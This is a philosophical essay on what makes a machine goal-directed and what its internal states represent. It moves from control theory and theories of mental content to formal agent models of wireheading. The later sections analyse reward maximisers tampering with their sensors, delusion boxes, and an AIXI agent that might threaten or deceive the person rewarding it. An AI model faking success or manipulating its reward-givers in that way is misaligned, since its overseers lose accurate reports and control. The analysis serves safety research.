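Something can resist a disturbance without having a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it, and nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum whose steel bob hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back to the centre, but the pendulum still has no goal.

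A stricter condition is that the system must sense the variable and compare it with a set value. The marble fails this condition, and Powers's test shows why it matters. The bowl contains no signal that an experimenter could alter while leaving the marble where it is, so it makes no sense to ask whether the marble controls its position or only a reading of it. Another option, which Tugby mentions in *Teleology*, is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Either way, the test is better at showing what a system controls than whether control amounts to having a goal.

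### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) argues that some machines that seem to have goals have none. He imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera around, fires at any part of the scene where the blue value passes a threshold, and then moves on. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

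Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, to no effect. In another variation, someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander also gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and lenses, but the robot behaves the same way because the module has no influence over the laser.

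The robot only carries out its program. Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He compares giving it a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever its present visual system registers as blue except in the case of holograms, to overfitting a curve. If anyone had the goal of removing blue, it was the people who built the robot, perhaps to attack terrorists in blue uniforms.

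Richard Kennaway, who had written about control theory on the same website, replied that the robot does have a goal. In the environment its designers had in mind, shooting blue objects destroys them, so the controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and the laser reduces the difference. Holograms are disturbances that the robot can't overcome, but it is still a control system when it encounters them. The designers may also have wanted the best possible destroyer of blue objects, but Kennaway attributed that further goal to them, not to the robot.

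Alexander objected that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. To him, the robot's behavior looked like simple stimulus and response, since it sees blue and fires. He also thought a real goal should be more stable. A robot whose goal was to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since that would leave more terrorists alive, but the robot that fires at blue would let anyone change its program. Kennaway answered that the environment closes the loop, as it does for a thermostat, and that it was better to start with a minimal notion of a goal than with one that requires reflection. Alexander eventually offered to restate the thesis to say that if even such a robot counts as having goals, those goals depend on context and the robot can't reflect on them.

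The two were partly arguing about how to use the word "goal", but they were also discussing a robot whose behavior can be checked. After it fires, it moves on without checking whether the blue has gone, whereas the light-avoiding robot keeps rolling until its reading falls. The laser robot does tend to keep blue objects scarce where lasers work on them, as Kennaway said, but it does not hold any reading down. If it were programmed to keep firing until the blue disappeared, it would stand in the hologram room shooting indefinitely. That would be a firmer kind of control, but no more useful to anyone who wanted the projector destroyed.

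If having the goal of removing blue from the world means treating a hologram or a lens as a problem to solve, neither version has that goal. Commenters imagined a robot that plans its shots using an incorrect model of colour. Alexander's original robot doesn't plan, so its behaviour gives no evidence about what a machine with a world model would do.

### Looking for what isn't there

A loop can run even when the thing it is supposed to find doesn't exist. In a room where every spot has a light level of 50, the light-avoiding robot will roll around until its battery runs out. We would naturally say the robot was seeking the dark the whole time.

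Cases like this were a problem for an early and influential account of purpose in machines, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay proposes to study purpose through an object's inputs and outputs, without considering its internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target has such a final condition, but a clock does not, although it runs in an orderly way.

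Rosenblueth and colleagues added that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error corrects the movement. For this, they wrote, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". One of their examples is a machine that tries to hit a moving light, steering by the light's direction and intensity. If it overshoots badly, the light makes it turn back too sharply, and its swings grow wider until it misses. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because the hand holding it swings further and further as it nears the mouth.

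On this account, a machine's goal is out in the world and belongs to the machine. Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in 1950 that a machine's goal need not match its designer's intention, because a weapon could turn out to home in reliably on people its designer never meant to hit. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that the account fails because a goal has to belong to an agent, and artefacts get their purposes from the living things that make or use them. If Nahas's view makes the designer's intention decisive, the weapon is a problem for it, as any design fault would be.

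The more immediate difficulty was that the torpedo's goal seems to require an actual ship. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) and, in a rejoinder the same year, raised the problem of goals whose object is missing. Israel Scheffler developed the problem in 1959. A prospector may dig for years in a valley that contains no gold. The digging is purposeful, but there is no gold to send signals or end up in the pan. Tugby gives the example of scientists searching in vain for a chemical element, and notes that a system can hardly get feedback from a target that doesn't exist.

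The essay's phrase about signals from the goal is wrong for the light-avoiding robot, even when the goal is present. A dark corner sends the robot no signal, and the robot steers by the light it moves away from. The essay's other phrase, about the margin of error, works better. In the evenly lit room, the robot has a reading of 50 and a set value of 10, and the error of 40 keeps the motors running. Both numbers are inside the robot, so no dark corner has to exist. But relying on the margin of error means giving up the essay's plan to ignore internal structure, because the set value is part of that structure.

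Another way to repair the account is to identify a machine's goal by what it would do in other circumstances, without looking inside it. On this view, the prospector is looking for gold because the prospector would collect gold if there were any. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) tests this idea on Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't waiting for cream. If its owner held out some salmon just as a mouse emerged, the cat might ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. One could add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in the way. But if "getting in the way" covers anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement is true of every cat, whatever it wants.

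The more familiar answer is that the prospector has an idea of gold. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, explains how this works for human action in general. Future health can't cause a person to exercise today, but the person's present representation of health can, together with other beliefs and desires. Some philosophers have extended this to every goal-directed system. They say that an internal representation of the goal determines what the goal is, even if the system never reaches it. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally have such representations.

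The robot's set value suggests how little a machine needs to search for something absent. The 10 is stored in the program whether or not there is any darkness, and it determines when the search will end. It is much less than a map or a description of a dark place, and one might reasonably refuse to call it a representation of anything. In 1978 Powers complained that decades of argument about inner purposes, including the work of Rosenblueth and colleagues, had been qualitative and had settled nothing. A stored set value at least gives an inner purpose a definite location and a numerical value.

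So a machine that can seek what isn't there needs some internal standard of success, which supports the early steps of Welch's argument. But we can't tell from the barren valley whether the machine seeks only to meet that standard, because the gold and a high internal count are both missing there. We could tell the two apart with fool's gold, since a lump of it would raise a gold-collecting robot's count without adding any gold.

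## What makes an internal state stand for gold

Welch's hard-wired detector misses gold dust and responds to pyrite (fool's gold), so a lump of pyrite raises the robot's count. Whether the count is then wrong depends on what the robot is counting. Welch described the response to pyrite as a false positive, which assumes that the detector's "yes" means "gold". If it meant only that the detector's output was high, or if it meant "gold or pyrite", the response would be correct.

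So we need a reason to say the state stands for one thing rather than another. Philosophers have looked for one since the 1970s, mostly with animals and people in mind. They want to explain how a physical state can be about something without relying on anyone who already understands it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the builders of a genuinely thinking robot would face the same task, because some of the robot's parts would have to be about things because of physical facts alone.

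### Gold, pyrite or a yellow glint

The simplest proposal is that a state stands for whatever causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter on the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, raises two problems for this "crude causal theory". Some things that are not cats cause a thinker's symbol for cats, and some cats fail to cause it. Welch's detector has the same problems, since pyrite triggers it and gold dust doesn't.

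On the crude theory, a state stands for whatever causes it. Pyrite causes the robot's state too, so the state stands for "gold or pyrite", and the robot is right whichever it picks up. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If her belief is partly about the fox because the fox caused it, then she correctly believes that there is a cat or a small fox. Any mistake would count as a correct belief in the same way. Many philosophers think that a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything.

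The *distal content problem* arises because the gold causes the "yes" through a chain of other causes, such as reflected light and a camera's signal. Each link causes the "yes" at least as reliably as the gold does, so causation alone gives no reason to choose the gold as what the "yes" stands for. Yet someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object some distance away, not the light coming from it or activity in the retina. Otherwise they would not try to walk over and sit on it. Welch's claim about the robot amounts to choosing the link nearest the "yes".

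Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems together "the hard problem", and consider 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. A theory might solve one problem at the expense of the other. For example, gold and pyrite both produce a yellow glint, which causes the robot's internal state. If the state stands for the glint, it no longer has to stand for "gold or pyrite", but it is then about light rather than anything in the ground.

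One early idea was that an internal state stands only for what causes it under normal conditions. In 1977 the philosopher Dennis Stampe applied this idea to tree rings. Twelve rings mean that a tree lived for twelve years if the weather was normal, since a very bad year may leave no ring. Normal conditions for the gold detector might include good light and ground without pyrite. But even in perfect conditions, gold affects the detector only through the light it reflects, so the idea doesn't help us decide whether the detector's state stands for the gold or the light. It is also unclear what counts as normal, since finding pyrite is normal in a valley full of it.

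### Bacteria that follow a magnet

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started his account from the idea of information. By his definition, an event indicates that something is the case only if it is the case and its probability, given the event and certain background conditions, is 1. An event therefore cannot indicate something false, so a detector that goes off in front of pyrite has not indicated gold.

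To explain how a state can misrepresent, Dretske said that it represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can fail to perform its function, as a damaged gland does when it stops secreting its hormone. Functions also help determine which of a state's causes it represents. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and the same column could serve as a pressure gauge, but in a thermometer it represents temperature because its function is to indicate temperature.

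Dretske illustrated a problem with this using ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to the oxygen-poor sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. This looks like a mistake if the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-poor conditions. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Evolution favoured the magnets for doing both, because they indicate oxygen-poor conditions by indicating the direction of the field.

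Welch's dark-seeking robot raises the same problem as the bacteria, since tape over its photocell has the same effect as the bar magnet has on them. If the photocell is its only sensor, the robot's state indicates a dark room by indicating a low reading. Dretske's account so far gives no reason to say that the state stands for the room rather than the reading.

Giving the bacteria a second sensor, for light, would not be enough, because their state might then stand for "magnetic field this way or less light". Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a creature represents a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A robot that met this condition might start with a photocell and later learn that the click of a wall switch, a closing blind or the sound of someone stumbling over a chair also goes with darkness. Its state would have no fixed list of signals to stand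 for, and the dark room would connect them.

All these routes end in the same memory cell, as Welch could point out. But that cell is the representation, so where the routes end doesn't settle what it represents. If it represented only its own value, it could never be wrong. On Dretske's view, then, Welch may be right about a robot that has one sensor and can't learn new signs, but not about a robot that can keep learning them.

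Philosophers dispute whether learning does this much. If misrepresentation required learning, no sense that an animal is born with could misrepresent the world, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning fails to show even that misrepresentation is possible. Fodor raised a similar difficulty about the end of training. Suppose a robot is trained on lumps of gold and then responds to pyrite in the field. We would like to call this an error, but the robot would have responded to the same pyrite during training, so perhaps it learned "gold or pyrite" all along. The trainer can reply that they meant gold, but that explains what the robot's state is about by relying on what is in the trainer's mind.

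### Errors that depend on gold

Fodor's own solution, which he published in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later refined, was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Pyrite makes a prospector think of gold only because gold does, and pyrite looks like gold. If gold didn't have this effect, neither would pyrite. But a prospector who learned to recognise pyrite would still think of gold on seeing gold. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. A state means gold if

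1. it is a law that gold causes the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because gold does, and not the other way round; and
3. this dependence holds at the time, and is not just a matter of which came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

Fodor's test works well for the prospector but not for Welch's detector. If gold turned green, it would no longer set off the detector, but pyrite still would, so pyrite's effect doesn't depend on gold's. Both depend on the yellow glint, so on Fodor's test the state would mean a glint, or something even closer to the circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for a creature that recognises dogs by a single visual pattern. If the creature has many ways to recognise dogs, there may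 be no single connection that all the others depend on, and the theory then gives the state no meaning.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised an objection in 1994 that involves something close to wireheading. An electrode in the right place could produce almost any event in a brain, whether or not dogs or gold ever produce it. Similarly, someone could write directly to the robot's memory even if gold had no effect on the robot. The second condition would then fail, so the state would not mean gold. This is hard to accept, because the mere possibility of tampering would then take away a record's meaning, yet genuine bank statements are about money even though people can forge them.

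Robert Rupert's 1999 theory avoids the electrode problem by counting only what actually happens to a creature during its life. It covers only symbols for natural kinds, such as gold or dogs, and holds that a symbol refers to the kind whose members are most effective at triggering it. Suppose the robot comes across ten deposits of gold, but six are dust and don't trigger its internal state. It also comes across five lumps of pyrite, which all trigger the state. Gold has triggered the state 40% of the time and pyrite 100%, so the state means pyrite, and the robot's four responses to gold are mistakes.

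The result is odd, but it follows from the idea that a state is about what it tracks best. Theories of this sort have trouble with a state that is wrong in the same way every time. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) makes this objection to Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, using colour as the example. Objects may turn out not to have the colours we see in them, and our experience of colour would then be wrong in the same way every time. A theory of content should leave that possibility open.

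### The frog and the speck

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. These are often flies, which feed the frogs, but frogs also snap at moving specks that aren't food. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether frogs are mistaken when they snap at such specks. Many look to natural selection for the answer but focus on different parts of it.

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, explains what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it. On her account, one system produces a representation, another responds to it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means danger. *Teleosemantics* treats the alarm calls of monkeys in the same way. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another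 and look down at a third. These responses make sense for leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those animals.

In the frog, the visual system produces the state and the prey-catching system uses it. Evolution kept the prey-catching system because it fed frogs, which it could do only when the state coincided with food. So the state means that there is frog food here now, and a frog that snaps at an inedible speck has made a mistake. This also explains why the state has distal content, since a frog can't live on reflected light or activity in its retina. The state may often be wrong, as long as it was right often enough in the past for its users to benefit.

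In Karen Neander's view, the state in a frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's eyes and brain are sensitive to. They are not sensitive to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. On this view, a frog that snaps at a speck has seen it correctly, even if it goes hungry. Errors are still possible, because a frog with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Neander added that the state doesn't represent the light or the retina, because evolution selected the visual system for responding to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

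We can apply both accounts to a gold-collecting robot if we give it a history. Suppose engineers build many versions, weigh the gold each brings back, and copy the best. On Millikan's account, the robot's internal state means gold, because gold made the digging and carrying worth copying, so a robot that picks up pyrite is mistaken. On Neander's account, the state means something like "shiny yellow lump", because the detector responds only to those surface features. Pyrite is a shiny yellow lump, so the detector makes no mistake when it responds to pyrite, even though the robot's owners wanted gold.

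With darkness, the accounts disagree at a different point. The photocell responds to light in the room by responding to light on its face, so on Neander's account the state is about the room, and it is wrong when tape covers the photocell. On Millikan's account, what the state is about depends on why darkness was useful. If the engineers copied the robots whose photocells lasted longest, the state may mean that the photocell is safe from strong light, in which case a robot with tape over its photocell is correct. If they copied the robots that reported the highest numbers and checked nothing else, the behaviour would have succeeded because it produced high numbers. Millikan's account therefore allows for a machine whose states are about its own signals, but this would be because of how the machine came about, not because it needs an internal state.

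The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a story to argue against relying so heavily on usefulness. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state is about there being fewer snorf, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red. As a test, he proposes planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and he predicts that the kimu will eagerly join them.

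Powers's test for a controlled variable would support Pietroski's view, since it also depends on what a creature does when someone separates two things that normally go together. This approach seems better for predicting what a machine will do next. Millikan's approach better explains why the machine exists and what would count as its working properly.

Goals are more like desires than perceptions, and the philosopher David Papineau has a theory that begins with desires. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that led evolution, or an individual's own learning, to favour it. But desires have many effects. A desire for food makes an animal move, eat, absorb nutrients and eventually leave more offspring, and all of these contributed to the desire's success. In a robot that learns from reward, the chain might be arm movement, gold in the hopper, a higher count and then a reward. Papineau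 suggests that a desire is for the most immediate effect specific to it. By that rule, the robot's goal would seem to be the gold rather than the count, but it is controversial whether the rule settles all such cases.

According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, after thirty years no approach has satisfactorily answered some of the most important objections, including the problem of choosing between such contents. The philosopher Frances Egan made much the same point in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, saying that neither information-based nor evolutionary accounts pick out contents as precise as the ones we usually assume.

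These disagreements are mostly about which external thing the frog represents. Hardly anyone thinks it represents the state of its own retina. Counting that agreement as evidence against Welch would be circular, because philosophers require any good theory to rule out the retina. The better evidence is that theories can meet this requirement without obvious cheating. Millikan and Neander both give a reason for choosing something external over the retina, without appealing to anyone's interpretation.

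But their reason relies on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles producing an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. Its parts therefore have no functions, and on most theories of this kind its thoughts are about nothing. Many people find that absurd. Some philosophers have responded by defining functions without history, for example by what a part would contribute to survival now.

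Welch thought that a robot with its own schematics and source code could learn what its goal really was. But if what an internal state stands for depends on its history, the schematics don't contain the answer. Two robots with identical circuits could have states that stand for different things if engineers copied one robot's design because it found gold and the other's because it found pyrite.

### A nature that nobody has seen

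People mean gold by "gold" even if pyrite would fool them. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known explanation in the 1970s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "water" already referred only to H2O in 1700, when nobody knew what water was made of. Speakers used the word for whatever hidden nature explained the look and behaviour of the liquid around them. In the same way, "gold" refers to the element with 79 protons. A medieval goldsmith who took pyrite for gold was wrong, even though nobody knew about protons yet. Putnam added that speakers can rely on one another. Most people who own a gold ring couldn't test it, but they use the word successfully because some people can test for gold.

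A machine could plausibly do this too. It would need contact with samples of gold, either directly or through the people it got the word from. It would also have to treat colour and shine as evidence of gold, not as what makes something gold. A hard-wired detector can't treat them that way, because nothing would make it take back a "yes". But suppose a robot keeps ten gold nuggets for reference and looks for more of whatever they are made of. When a yellow find leaves a black streak on a tile and the nuggets leave yellow ones, the robot throws the find away and relies less on colour from then on. If it would also accept a chemist's correction, it would meet Putnam's condition about as well as most people who own gold.

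The ten nuggets are samples not only of gold but also of metal and of things small enough to carry, so something has to determine which kind the robot is after. People face the same problem and solve it partly by intending to name a kind of substance. A full theory would have to explain that intention or provide an equivalent. The samples may also contain more than one kind of substance. What people called jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a robot sent to find "whatever this jade is made of" might have to choose between them.

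The account is of little use for darkness, which has no hidden nature to discover. Tape over a photocell produces a small amount of real darkness in the wrong place, rather than a counterfeit with a different internal structure. Unlike the gold collector, which has to represent what it has found, the dark-seeking robot has to represent where it is dark.

Welch expected the gold collector to stop applying the word "gold" to yellow rocks once it learned about its internal signal. A robot that uses the word as Kripke and Putnam describe would be making a mistake about chemistry if it did this. It could learn what gold is by studying the nuggets, but by studying its detector it would learn only how it had been recognising them. Similarly, a person who learns about the retina doesn't conclude that gold is retinal activity.

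### Connecting symbols to things

Stevan Harnad named a related difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A program may connect the symbol "gold" to "metal", "yellow" and "valuable", and those to further symbols, without any of them meaning anything to the program. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters you don't understand. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the ability to sort things by sight, sound or touch, and building the rest out of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then understand "zebra" from a description.

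A robot with a camera and a hopper has a connection between its symbols and the world, which a program that only manipulates symbols lacks. But that connection doesn't determine what a symbol is about. Welch's detector connects "gold" to yellow glints as strongly as to gold, so the disjunction and distal content problems remain even after the symbol is grounded.

In *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) discuss whether robots could have what some researchers call "first hand semantics", meanings that belong to the robot and not just to its designers. The case for it is strongest with robots that learn or evolve their own ways of using signals, often ones that their makers can't interpret. Ziemke and Sharkey also describe Elmer and Elsie, two electronic tortoises that W. Grey Walter built between 1948 and 1950. The tortoises approached moderate light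 and avoided bright light, but when their batteries were low, they headed for the bright light in their hutch, where they could recharge. A tortoise's response to bright light therefore depended on its battery as well as its light reading, although Walter had wired it to respond that way.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose work Ziemke and Sharkey apply to robots, described how a tick finds its host. The smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin makes the tick drop from its branch, the touch of hair makes it crawl, and warmth makes it bore in and drink. The tick responds to three signs of a mammal in turn, but it need not represent the mammal itself. A robot might similarly collect gold without representing it, by approaching a glint, then grabbing anything heavy, then dropping anything that touched its hopper. In Dretske's learner, by contrast, the various signs all lead to the same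 state, which can then guide new behaviour.

### Borrowed meaning

Von Uexküll also held that a machine follows rules people put into it, while a living thing follows its own. Many philosophers say something similar about content. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and can read it. The objection is that if the gold collector's states are about gold only in this way, the goal is really the designer's.

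Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tested this idea on the coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter, and sometimes when someone inserts a worthless slug. Only the intentions of the machine's makers and users make accepting the slug an error. If someone moved the machine to Panama, it would also accept the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which have the same size, weight and metal as the US quarter. US quarters would count as slugs there. Dennett would count the first balboa it accepted as a correct detection if the local Pepsi franchise had chosen the machine for its ability to detect balboas. If the machine had arrived by accident, that first acceptance would mean nothing in particular. Similarly, a company that wanted pyrite could buy Welch's robot and use it unchanged, and picking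 up gold would then be a mistake.

Fodor thought the example was irrelevant to people, because such machines have only borrowed content. Dennett replied that the same rules apply to us. Suppose someone on a distant planet sees an animal that looks exactly like a horse but belongs to another species. Fodor and others think there must be a fact about whether this person believes it is a horse or has a new belief about the other animal. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact beyond the interpretation that makes best sense of the person's behaviour, situation and history. To make this more plausible, he imagines someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect them. However clever the robot becomes, its purposes derive from the sleeper's. Dennett argues that natural selection likewise shaped us as vehicles for our genes, so our meanings are borrowed too.

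If Dennett is right, Welch can't say that the robot's *real* goal is its signal, because there is no hidden fact about which goal is real. Interpreters could still ask which description lets them predict more with less effort. For a robot that ignores every chance to tamper with its count, that description will usually be "it wants gold".

Neander (2015), in *Why I’m not a Content Pragmatist*, doubted that views of this kind are stable. They are meant as an alternative to saying that meaning is non-physical, that it doesn't exist, or that natural facts determine it. Neander argued that, when pressed, they risk turning into one of these positions. One reason is that interpreters need thoughts with content to interpret anything, and if only interpretation can give thoughts content, it is unclear what gives the interpreters' own thoughts theirs.

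The claim that a robot's content is borrowed doesn't support Welch either. A robot that borrows its content from a designer who wants gold has a state about gold, not about a high count. Borrowed content can be quite specific. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains that, in Millikan's theory, a screwdriver can inherit from its user the function of driving one particular screw into one particular piece of wood. Someone may object that a robot with only borrowed content has no goals of its own, but then it lacks the goal of raising its count as well as the goal of finding gold.

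Showing that an internal state stands for gold, whatever makes it do so, also leaves part of Welch's question open. A robot whose stored count is about gold might still overwrite that count, knowing the new one is wrong, if its rule for choosing actions scores the count and not the gold.

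## Goals defined over sensor readings and goals defined over the world

Researchers can specify exactly how a machine chooses its actions, then work out whether a machine that followed this rule would overwrite its own count. They usually call the machine an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions and receives observations in return. The agent forecasts the possible outcomes of each action, scores each outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results to get the action's value. It then takes the action with the highest value.

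Agents of this kind can differ in what they score. A *reward maximiser* scores the reward signal it will receive. If P(*r* | *a*) is the probability of receiving reward *r* after action *a*, and Σ means adding up over all the possibilities, then

value of *a* = Σ P(*r* | *a*) × *r*.

A *history scorer* applies a utility function *U* to the whole record *h* of its actions and observations:

value of *a* = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × *U*(*h*).

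A *model scorer* applies a utility function *u* to the states *s* that its world model predicts:

value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*).

Anja Heinisch (2012) points out in *Universal agents and utility functions* that the reward maximiser is a special case of the history scorer. The agent observes its reward, so *U* can score a history by the rewards it contains. The model scorer's formula contains no reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016) say in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that this makes it easy to believe such an agent won't wirehead.

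### A room, a cellar and a roll of tape

Suppose the dark-seeking robot is in a room lit at 500 lux, about as bright as an office, and a nearby cellar is at 5 lux. The robot can stay where it is, set off for the cellar, or put tape over its light sensor. If it sets off, it reaches the cellar with probability 0.9 and otherwise remains in the room, so the expected light level is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 54.5 lux. The tape blocks all the light, so the sensor reads 0.

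| Action | Expected reading | Expected light around the robot | Expected light if the model wrongly treats tape as darkening the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Walk to the cellar | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Tape the sensor | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A reward maximiser that gets more reward for lower readings will use the tape. A model scorer that scores darker surroundings higher will walk to the cellar, even though it predicts that the tape would reduce the reading to 0.

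A history scorer's behaviour depends on *U*. If *U* rewards only low readings, the robot tapes its sensor. But the tape gives a reading of exactly 0 and the cellar gives 5, so a designer could make *U* treat a sudden drop to 0 as a failure. The robot would then walk to the cellar, unless it had thin tape that let through 1% of the light. With that tape over its sensor, it would read 5 in the bright room too. Since the history includes actions, *U* could also penalise using tape, but the robot might then press its sensor against a wall, so the designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

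The model scorer can fail in a different way. If its model wrongly predicts that tape darkens the whole room, it will expect 0 lux from taping and choose the tape. It can make this choice without being certain of the prediction. If it gives the prediction a probability of *q*, it expects 500 × (1 − *q*) lux after taping, which is less than 54.5 when *q* is above 0.891.

A reward maximiser that isn't certain the tape will block its sensor has the same threshold as the model scorer, because the arithmetic is the same. It uses the tape once it is about 89% sure that tape lowers the reading, whereas the model scorer has to be that sure that tape darkens the room. The reward maximiser's belief is true, so learning more about tape will only confirm its choice, but the model scorer would go to the cellar if it found out that its belief was false.

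Hibbard (2013) accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that scoring an agent's model of the world works only if the model is accurate, but points out that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

An accurate model also has to include the sensor. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed, and an agent that kept succeeding when someone rewired them would need a world model to track what each mechanism does. The paper presents a theorem that if an agent with a known utility function does nearly as well as possible after every such local change, its behaviour is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts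 of the environment that matter to its goal. So a robot that still found the dark after people had added lenses and tape and changed its wiring would have to contain, in some form, information about how its sensor works.

### The delusion box

Tape is a crude way to control a sensor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) asked what very capable agents would do if they could control their sensors perfectly. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops any program that conflicts with what it has observed. No real computer could run AIXI, but it lets researchers study what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

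The standard AIXI is a reward maximiser. Heinisch compares its calculation to raising bars on a screen as high as possible without being able to connect them to any pattern in the world. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, a sufficiently smart AIXI might threaten or deceive that person, or have someone else replace them. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* similarly argues that such an agent would hack its input channel if it got the chance.

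Ring and Orseau represent this chance with a *delusion box*, which every observation passes through on its way from the world to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, and the agent doesn't know it's there. Once the agent has found the box, it can make itself observe anything it likes.

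A reward maximiser would program the box to report the highest possible reward at every step. An agent that seeks a goal would also use the box if it judges success by testing its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker gets credit for passing its test only once, and the credit halves with each step the agent takes to pass. Suppose a sequence of 3 observations would pass the test, but the actual work would take 10 steps. Faking success is then worth at least 1/8 times the probability that the box exists, and doing the work is worth 1/1,024. The agent will therefore prefer to fake success if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/128.

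Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets credit for correctly predicting its next observation. It would have the box produce monotonous observations, much as an agent that minimised its prediction errors might stay in a dark room. Their last agent seeks knowledge by trying to make observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little from a signal it wrote itself, so it has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time.

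Ring and Orseau conclude that the three agents that use the box are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". This is close to Welch's view of the dark-seeking robot, and it seems right for these agents. But the knowledge-seeker also calculates its score from its own history, and it still has a reason to observe the world. So some agents that score only their own histories will avoid deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau's argument about the knowledge-seeker assumes that it already knows its true environment, and they only expect a version that must learn its environment to behave similarly.

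### When a reward maximiser must use the box

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates the bounds behind the claim about reward maximisers. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so using the box is worth at least *P*. If it doesn't use the box, it gets *r* on average when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, so not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). The agent must therefore use the box when

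*P* > *P* × *r* + 1 − *P*, which gives *P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

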